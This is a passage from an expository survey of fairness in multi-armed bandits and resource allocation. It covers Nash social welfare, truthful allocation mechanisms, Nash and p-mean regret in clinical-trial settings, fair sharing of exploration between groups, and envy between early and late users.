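Constraints can also protect agents who share the outcome of each choice, as in the conference example. Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, let a designer promise each agent i a fraction Cᵢ of the most it could get. The learner maximises total utility subject to these promises. If the fractions add up to at most 1, there is always a policy that keeps every promise.

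One objection to the product rule is that it doesn't let the designer choose the guarantees. Suppose each of two agents gets 1 from its own arm and 0 from the other, and the first is promised one third and the second two thirds. The product rule gives each agent half, so the second gets less than it was promised.

However, a weighted product can keep these promises. Maximising u₁^(1/3) × u₂^(2/3) gives the agents exactly one third and two thirds. In general, if the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the first-order condition for the best policy p* becomes

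w₁u₁(q)/u₁(p*) + … + w_N u_N(q)/u_N(p*) ≤ 1

for every other policy q. Taking q to be agent i's favourite arm shows that the agent gets at least wᵢ times its maximum.

Constraints can guarantee agents more than weights can when the agents partly agree. If two agents have similar tastes, a policy may be able to give both 80% of their maximum, but no weights that add up to 1 guarantee this. The difference is also large when there are many agents and few arms. With a hundred agents and two arms, maximising the ordinary product may give a lone dissenter their preferred arm in only 1% of the rounds, while a designer can use constraints to guarantee every agent half of their maximum.

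These guarantees hold only approximately during learning. The main algorithm of Manupriya and colleagues uses high estimates of what each agent receives and low estimates of what it is guaranteed, so agents can receive too little at first. The algorithm's regret in total utility is of order √T, but the shortfalls from the guaranteed amounts can add up to order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million rounds before constants. The total shortfall can be larger than the regret because an agent's guaranteed amount depends on its favourite arm, which the learner may rarely pull.

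In a test with film ratings, the agents were 6,039 users, the arms were 18 genres, and each user was promised 1/18 of their maximum. The algorithm lost less total utility than an Explore-First version but left users further short of the promised amounts.

### When goods cannot be split

Dual averaging works because many similar items arrive, so sending someone five deliveries out of six is almost the same as giving them five-sixths of each one. With only a few unique goods, finding the division with the largest product is hard even when all the values are known. Suppose two people agree on the value of every good. Their total utility is then the same for every division, so the product is largest when their shares are as equal in value as possible. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would prove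 P = NP.

Researchers therefore look for efficient algorithms that come close to the best geometric mean. When values are additive, the best ones guarantee about 69.2% of it. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) reports that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 93.5% unless P = NP. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowers this limit to about 92.9%, assuming the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim that certain problems are hard to approximate.

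The figure of 69.2%, which is e^(−1/e), was the best guarantee known from 2018 until July 2026. Viswanathan (2026), in *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm*, improved on it by what he estimates to be only about 10⁻⁸⁰. The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which each agent can hold a mixture of several bundles, and then converts the mixtures into whole goods. The standard conversion lowers the average logarithm of the agents' utilities by at most 1/e. The loss is that large only when the very valuable goods in every agent's mixture add up to about 63% of a single good and the rest are minor goods. In such cases, the new algorithm hands out the valuable goods first and then gives more of the minor goods to agents who did not get a valuable one.

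The problem is easier if all the agents have the same values. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) cites a method whose error can be limited to any chosen fraction of the most valuable good's value. Values that are not additive make the problem harder, and when extra goods bring diminishing returns and agents have different weights, the best guarantee is about 28% of the optimum. For the broader class in which a bundle is never worth more than its parts separately, *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of order √N of the best weighted geometric mean.

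### When agents misreport their values

The learner also relies on the agents to report how much they value the goods. As with the shared radio, an agent can gain under the product rule by misreporting its relative values. If West claims values of 0.79 for bread and 0.21 for vegetables, it still gets all the vegetables, and its share of the bread rises from 17% to 37%. West's true utility rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and East's falls from 0.67 to 0.51.

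Cole and colleagues remove this incentive with the *partial allocation mechanism*, which throws away some of the goods:

1. Find the division with the largest product.
2. For each agent i, find the division that would have the largest product if i were absent.
3. Give agent i only a fraction fᵢ of its share from step 1, where fᵢ is the product of the other agents' utilities in step 1 divided by their product in step 2.

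Agent i's final utility, fᵢuᵢ, equals the product of all the agents' utilities in step 1 divided by a number that doesn't depend on i's report. The agent therefore wants step 1 to maximise the product using its true values, which happens if it reports them honestly. In the example, West ends up with 0.33 if it is honest and 0.31 if it tells the lie above.

Every agent keeps at least 1/e, or about 36.8%, of the utility it would get under the product rule. As explained earlier, if one agent is removed, the other agents' percentage gains add up to at most 100%. Their product grows the most when these gains are equal, by a factor of (1 + 1/(N − 1))^(N−1), which is always below e. The guaranteed fraction is the reciprocal of this factor, so it is 50% for two agents and 38.7% for ten. No mechanism in which agents do best by reporting their values honestly can guarantee every agent more than (N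 + 1)/(2N) of its utility under the product rule. This limit is 75% for two agents and approaches 50% as N grows.

The waste can be severe. East keeps half of its share and West keeps two thirds, so both pantries get a utility of 0.33. Splitting every delivery equally would give each of them 0.50 and also leave no reason to lie. With two agents, the designer can calculate both outcomes and use the better one. Partial allocation always gives two agents the same fraction of their total value for all the goods, so they agree on which outcome is better, and neither can gain by lying.

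A mechanism can waste less when many agents compete for each good. Cole and colleagues give the example of Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, where citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. For such cases they propose a second mechanism, whose guarantee depends on the goods' prices in the market with equal budgets. If each agent has one token and every good costs at least ten, each agent gets more than 90% of the utility it would get under the product rule.

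Both mechanisms need the agents' values before dividing anything. An algorithm that learns values from feedback after each delivery gives agents repeated chances to misreport, and the regret bounds for dual averaging assume that agents always report truthfully.

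## Who bears the cost of exploration: people served at different times and in different groups

Even when feedback is honest, somebody has to try an option before anyone can learn what it is worth. In a clinical trial that treats one patient per round, patients who receive a poor drug early help later patients get a better one. The same can happen between groups if one group does most of the testing and another uses the results.

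### One patient per round

Suppose drug k has the same mean reward μₖ for every patient, such as a probability of cure, and let μ* be the mean of the best drug. Let mₜ be the expected reward of patient t, calculated before the trial begins. It therefore averages over the results of earlier patients and over any random choices by the learner. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) treat each patient as an agent and compare two measures:

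average regret = μ* − (m₁ + … + m_T)/T

Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ × … × m_T)^(1/T)

Both are losses per round, whereas most regrets in earlier sections add up over the run. Here are two plans for four patients when the best drug has a mean of 0.9:

| Expected rewards, in order of treatment | Average regret | Nash regret | Regret of the last patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 |
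| 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

Both plans have the same average regret, although the first plan puts the whole loss on one patient. Nash regret is almost twice as high for the first plan. Some researchers evaluate only the last choice, and by that measure the first plan would be perfect.

The geometric mean never exceeds the average, so Nash regret is at least as large as average regret. No algorithm can guarantee average regret below order √(K/T), and the same therefore holds for Nash regret. Barman and colleagues prove a bound of order √(K log T / T), which is within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

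The best rate for the geometric mean of N agents, T^((N−1)/N), doesn't apply here, even though there are as many agents as rounds. That rate is slow because of tables in which one agent has almost nothing to gain while the others do well. Here, all patients have the same best drug, so if μ* is tiny, nobody has much to lose, and Nash regret can't exceed μ*.

### Why the standard algorithm fails

Barman and colleagues show that the standard upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) can have a Nash regret of almost 1. In their example, one drug always works and the other has a mean reward of (2e)^(−T), which is practically zero. UCB returns to the useless drug whenever that drug's confidence radius is wide enough. This happens about a dozen times in a trial with 1,000 patients, so the average regret is only about 0.012.

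However, the useless drug almost certainly never works, so we can predict before the trial which patients will receive it. Each of these patients has an expected reward below e^(−1000). Seven of them are enough to bring the geometric mean of all 1,000 expected rewards below 0.001.

The example is extreme. If the poor drug cured 1% of patients, giving it to a dozen would only lower the geometric mean to about 0.95. The result also depends on how the learner chooses the dozen. If it drew them at random from the 1,000, everyone would have an expected reward of about 0.988 and Nash regret would be only 0.012, even if the drug were useless and a dozen patients still received it.

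The repaired algorithm has two phases:

1. For the first 16√(KT log T / log K) rounds, choose an arm uniformly at random.
2. After that, pull the arm with the highest *Nash confidence bound*, μ̂ₖ + 4√(μ̂ₖ log T / nₖ), where μ̂ₖ is the average reward of arm k and nₖ its number of pulls.

Choosing drugs at random in the first phase protects the early patients, at least in expectation. Each has a 1/K chance of getting the best drug, so mₜ is at least μ*/K. If a share f of all patients are in this phase, the geometric mean falls by a factor of at most K^f. With five drugs, exploring on 1% of the patients reduces welfare by at most 1.6%.

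In the second phase, the bonus shrinks with the estimated mean, so the learner quickly abandons nearly useless drugs. This is how the two indices compare after 1,000 pulls in a trial with 10,000 patients:

| Average reward so far | Standard upper bound | Nash confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.136 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.146 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.636 | 0.771 |

If the algorithm used this index from the start, a good drug that failed on its first patient would have an index of 0 and never be tried again. The first phase prevents this by pulling every arm enough times for its average to be informative.

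Any arm that the learner still uses after n pulls has a mean of at least about μ* − 8√(μ* log T / n). Summing these gaps as for an ordinary bandit gives a loss of order √(K log T / T) per round. The loss of the algorithm as described has an extra factor of √(log K), which a second version removes by exploring until some arm's total reward passes a threshold. If the length of the trial is unknown, the learner can start with a guess and keep doubling it, but this introduces another factor of log T.

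With five drugs and 10,000 patients, √(K log T / T) is about 0.07, but the constants make a large difference. Under the formula for the first phase, more than 7,000 of the patients receive a drug chosen at random. The proven bound on Nash regret stays above 1 until there are roughly 100,000 patients.

### Returning to ordinary confidence bounds

*P-mean regret* replaces the geometric mean in Nash regret with any p-mean of the patients' expected rewards. If we again call the exponent r, then r = 1 gives average regret and r = 0 gives Nash regret.

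*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024) uses ordinary UCB after a period of uniform exploration, and proves a regret bound of order √(K/T), up to logarithms, for exponents between 0 and 1. It excludes the example with a useless drug by assuming that every arm's mean exceeds a minimum of order √K / T^(1/4). Sarkar and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* that this assumption is very restrictive. With the stated constants and five arms, the minimum is above 1 until there are more than 20 billion rounds.

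Their own algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, needs only that no mean is negative. It uses ordinary UCB too, but the data determine when exploration ends. The learner pulls all the arms once in random order, then again in a new random order, and so on. Each arm's confidence radius is

w = 2√(2σ² log T / n),

where σ measures the spread of the rewards and can be set to 1/2 if they lie between 0 and 1. For exponents of −1 or more, the stopping rule amounts to exploring until some arm's average reward is about six times its radius.

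At that point, w is at most about a fifth of μ*. UCB only picks drugs whose means are within 2w of the best, so every later patient gets a drug with more than half the best mean, and UCB never picks the useless drug in the counterexample again. During the exploration phase, the random order gives every patient an expected reward of at least μ*/K.

If the best of five drugs cures 90% of patients, exploration takes about 4,000 patients in a trial of 10,000 and 6,000 in a trial of a million. Barman and colleagues' fixed formula would use roughly 100,000 in the larger trial. In simulations with 50 arms, Welfarist-UCB's Nash regret also fell much faster than the earlier algorithm's. The proof allows individual rewards to be negative, which matters in medicine because a drug that helps on average can still harm some patients.

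Exploration takes longer when the drugs are weaker, because the number of rounds grows like 1/(μ*)². If the best drug cured 10% of patients, exploration would cover almost half of the million patients.

### The price of stricter fairness

Negative exponents give even more weight to the patients with the lowest expected rewards. Welfarist-UCB has a regret of order K^((|r|+1)/2) / √T for these exponents, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on r. In *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026) find the best possible dependence on the number of arms. It is √K for exponents from −1 to 0, and K^(|r|/2) below −1. For ten arms, a million rounds and σ = 1, the formulas give:

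| Exponent r | Welfarist-UCB | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| −2 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| −5 | 1 | 0.32 |

Uniform exploration is wasteful because it keeps each patient's chance of getting the best arm at 1/K for too long. Suppose only one of ten arms has a positive mean, and testing an arm takes n pulls. Testing all ten in parallel gives 10n patients each a one in ten chance of getting the good arm. At r = −2, a patient with a tenth of the best reward has a weight of 10² = 100 in the formula, so these patients together contribute 1,000n.

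The learner could instead test the arms one after another in random order and stay with the good arm once it finds it. During the j-th test, a patient's chance of getting the good arm is j/10, so the weight is (10/j)². The ten tests contribute (100 + 25 + 11 + … + 1)n, or about 155n.

The new algorithm, UCB-HARE, uses a similar idea. It puts the arms in random order and gives the j-th arm a number of pulls proportional to 1/j. Once the data show that some arm has a positive mean, the learner pairs each further test with a pull of that arm. This keeps expected rewards from falling too low while it searches for the best arm. Even so, the last row of the table shows that under very strict fairness with ten arms, a million rounds may not be enough for a useful guarantee.

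### Arms described by features

A trial might compare hundreds of combinations of dose, timing and drug, which is too many to test separately. In a *linear bandit*, d numbers describe each arm (here, a combination), and the arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are unknown but the same for every arm, so each pull also provides information about the other arms.

Sawarni and colleagues (2023) proved a Nash regret bound of order d^(5/4) / √T for this problem, ignoring logarithmic factors here and below. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) reduces the bound to d/√T, which matches the known lower bound. With 100 features (d = 100), the new bound is about three times smaller.

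Choosing uniformly among very many arms could give almost every patient a poor arm, so exploration has to protect patients differently here. In about half of the exploration rounds, the learner chooses arms that make its estimates of the weights as precise as possible. In the other half, it draws an arm from a distribution whose average is c, a central point of the set of arms.

The point c is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of all averages of arms. If x* is the best arm, a geometric theorem implies that the point c − (x* − c)/d also lies inside this set. Its mean reward can't be negative, because no arm's is. Writing μ(c) for the mean reward at c, we get

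μ(c) − (μ* − μ(c))/d ≥ 0, and so μ(c) ≥ μ*/(d + 1).

A patient whose arm is drawn from this distribution can therefore expect at least 1/(d + 1) of the best reward, however many arms there are.

As in Welfarist-UCB, the data determine when exploration ends and a standard linear bandit algorithm takes over. The method did better than the 2023 algorithm on problems built from two web-search datasets. But with ten features, rewards between 0 and 1 and a best mean of 0.9, the version with a proven guarantee must explore for more than half a million rounds in a run of a million.

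### What happens within a single run

Nash regret uses each patient's expected reward, averaged over all the ways the trial could have gone. In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Avishek Ghosh objects that a trial happens only once. What matters to the patients, he argues, is the sequence of treatments they actually receive. He proposes to take the geometric mean within each run first:

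trajectory-wise Nash regret = μ* − E[ (μ(a₁) × … × μ(a_T))^(1/T) ],

where aₜ is the arm that patient t receives. *High-probability Nash regret* omits the expectation. It is the loss in a single run, and the aim is to bound it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The differences are easiest to see without any learning. Suppose two drugs have means of 0.9 and 0.1, and a large trial assigns them in one of three ways:

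| | Nash regret | Trajectory-wise regret | Loss in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss decides for everybody | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 or 0.8 |
| A separate coin toss for each patient | 0.4 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Strict alternation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Separate coins and strict alternation both give each drug to about half of the patients, but their Nash regrets differ because only the coins give every patient the same expected reward. One coin has the same Nash regret as separate coins, although it exposes everybody to the same gamble. The trajectory-wise measure also averages over that shared gamble, so its effect appears only in the last column.

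Barman and colleagues had already considered the trajectory-wise version and set it aside, because it doesn't assess each patient's prospects before chance is resolved. This is the same dispute over ex ante and ex post welfare as in the case of Ann and Bob. Both sides use the drugs' mean rewards instead of the actual results. With actual results, a single failed treatment would make the geometric mean zero even if every patient had received the best drug.

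The same problem returns if some drug has a mean of exactly zero, because testing it on one person in a million then scores as badly as giving it to everyone. But a learner that never tries a drug can't find out whether it is the best one. Ghosh concludes that no learner can bring trajectory-wise regret to zero on every table if tables may include a drug with a mean of zero.

He therefore assumes that every mean is at least some positive number μ_min, which can be very small and which the learner need not know. In a run of 10,000 rounds where the best mean is 0.9, one pull of an arm with a mean of 0.01 lowers the geometric mean by about 0.05%. With a mean of 0.000001, the drop is only about 0.14%.

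Adding a constant to every reward would guarantee such a floor without changing which drug is best, but it would also give less weight to losses during exploration.

The algorithm, RR-NCB, pulls the arms in a fixed rotation until one arm's total reward reaches a threshold, then uses a Nash confidence bound with different constants. To analyse it, Ghosh writes the geometric mean of a run as μ* × e^(−D), where D is the average of log(μ*/μ(aₜ)) over the run. Since 1 − e^(−D) is at most D, the loss is at most μ* × D, so he only has to bound a sum.

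Each exploration round adds at most log(1/μ_min) to this sum. After exploration, the learner very probably never uses an arm with a mean below μ*/64. For the remaining arms, the logarithm is at most 64 times the relative gap (μ* − μ(aₜ))/μ*, and the usual argument for confidence bounds applies. The trajectory-wise regret is then of order

√(K log T / T) + K log T × log(1/μ_min) / T.

For five arms, a million rounds and μ_min = 0.001, the two terms are about 0.008 and 0.0005, ignoring constants. The bound for a single run has log(KT/δ) in place of log T in both terms. Up to logarithmic factors, the stricter measures therefore have the same rate as Nash regret.

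The constants are again large. The proof requires one arm to collect a total reward of 3,780 log T before exploration ends. For 10,000 rounds, that is almost 35,000, which is more than the whole run could yield. Ghosh's simulations ran for at most 10,000 rounds, and regret still fell as the runs got longer, so they presumably used a lower threshold. Trajectory-wise regret was higher than Nash regret in these tests, but the gap narrowed over time.

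### Bargaining over who explores

Who explores depends on more than the order of arrival. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies N groups that could each learn alone but do better by sharing their data. In each round, a member of one group arrives, and the learner may use only the arms open to that group. An arm has the same mean reward for everyone who can use it. A group's regret measures its losses against the best arm open to it.

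A group's utility is the regret it saves compared with learning alone. Learning alone therefore has zero utility, and corresponds to failing to reach an agreement in Nash's bargaining problem. The fair solution maximises the product of the groups' savings.

In the main example, groups A and B share arm 1, which has a mean of 0. Group A can also use arm 2, with a mean of 0.5, and group B can use arm 3, with a mean of 0.7. Rewards have a standard deviation of 1. In the long run, a group needs about 2 log T/Δ² pulls to rule out an arm whose mean is Δ below that of the group's best arm. Alone, A would need 8 log T pulls of arm 1, each losing 0.5, and B would need about 4.1 log T pulls, each losing 0.7.

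If they share data, 8 log T pulls are enough for both. Suppose B makes a share y of these pulls. In units of log T, A saves 4y and B saves 2.86 − 5.6y. The product of the savings is largest at y ≈ 0.26:

| | A's regret | B's regret | A's saving | B's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 4 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest total regret | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Largest product of savings | 2.98 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 1.43 |

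Total regret is lowest when A does all the testing, because each test adds less regret for A than for B. A then gains nothing from cooperation, while B learns from A's tests without doing any of its own. Baek and Farias prove that whenever one group's best arm is worse than every other group's, cooperation does not reduce that group's regret under any policy with the lowest total regret.

UCB produces this outcome without any information about groups. A tries arm 1 again whenever the arm's upper confidence bound rises above 0.5, and each new pull lowers the bound. The bound therefore almost never reaches 0.7, where B would have to try the arm.

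Some cases involve no conflict. If arm 1 were best for A but not for B, A would keep pulling it anyway, and B would learn about it without A giving up any reward.

#### An algorithm for sharing the burden

The fair algorithm, PF-UCB, divides the tests according to the product rule:

1. Use the current averages to estimate what share of each arm's tests each group should make.
2. Find the arms that have the highest upper confidence bound for at least one group.
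3. If the arriving group can use one of these arms and has made no more than its share of the tests, pull it. Otherwise, pull the arm with the highest average for that group.

In the long run, no other reasonable algorithm achieves a higher product of savings. In the example, total regret is 10% higher than under the policy that minimises it. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, it was 4.7% higher.

Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the share of the total saving that the fair solution gives up. In the example, it is about 14%. In general, they prove that it is at most

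1 − ρ(2√N − 1)/N,

where ρ is the smallest saving that any group could achieve at best, divided by the largest. For two groups with the same potential saving, this is 8.6%, and for fifty such groups it is 74%. Randomly generated problems were usually much less costly, with a median price of 7% for three groups and 1.5% for fifty. But the median reached 52% for fifty groups in a structure where one group could use every arm and each of the others had only two.

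#### The warfarin study

The warfarin study uses records of 5,700 patients who took this blood thinner. The right dose can differ by a factor of ten between patients, and a wrong one can be dangerous. Baek and Farias fitted a linear model to the records, with three dose levels as arms, and calculated the long-run savings for three racial groups, labelled A, B and C:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
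| Regret when learning alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Saving under the lowest total regret | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Saving under the largest product | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

Minimising total regret spares groups A and B more than 90% of the regret they would have on their own, but spares group C only 10%. Under the product rule, C's saving more than triples, mostly at B's expense, while the total saving falls by less than 1%. When the researchers grouped patients by age instead, the product rule made less difference and reduced the total saving by about 6%. These figures come from formulas for very long runs, so they don't show how patients would fare early in a real trial.

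In the basic model with separate arms, group size does not affect the solution, because each group's regret grows like log T however rarely its members arrive, and changing the units of a group's savings does not change which solution maximises the product. If group A in the earlier example made up only 1% of the patients, it would still do about three quarters of the testing, so its average member would lose about 200 times as much as the average member of group B. A weighted product could take size into account, but someone would have to justify the weights.

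The framework also takes each group's options as given. If group A has worse drugs because nobody has paid for better ones, sharing the tests fairly doesn't correct that. Baek and Farias acknowledge that unequal access may itself be unfair, but treat it as a separate problem because it would remain even if every mean were known.

### Envy between early and late users

Exploration can also create inequality between people with identical tastes and options. In *Envious Explore and Exploit*, Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025) consider users who return every round, such as drivers who rely on a navigation app each morning. Rewards change from round to round but stay the same within a round. The first driver to try a route reveals how congested it is that day, and later drivers benefit.

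In their example, there are two users and two arms, and each arm's reward for the day is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first user gets arm 1. If it pays at least 1/2, the second user gets it too, and otherwise the second user gets arm 2. The first user expects 1/2, while the second expects

1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8.

Ben-Porat and colleagues measure *envy* by the largest difference between two users' total rewards. If the same user always comes second, envy grows by 1/8 per round on average, reaching about 125 after 1,000 rounds. If the order is random each round, the advantages partly cancel, so envy grows only like √T and averages about 7 after 1,000 rounds.

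The system may also be able to influence the order, for example by suggesting a later departure to the driver who is behind. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that envy then stays below a limit of order N/δ, where N is the number of users and δ measures how strongly the system can influence the order. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

Giving both users the same arm every day would also prevent envy. Each would then expect a reward of 1/2, so the second user would lose 1/8 per round and the first would gain nothing. For rewards like these, Ben-Porat and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses information from earlier users only while envy stays within a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, it achieves almost half the additional welfare that sharing information makes possible.

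Maximising the product would not mean sacrificing the second user's gain, since the product never falls when one person gains and nobody loses. The inequality itself also lowers the product only slightly. With a fixed order, the users average 0.5 and 0.625, for a geometric mean of 0.559. Taking turns going first would raise it to 0.5625, only 0.6% higher. Someone who always has to go first might still reasonably complain, especially as the system could remove most of the disadvantage by changing the order.
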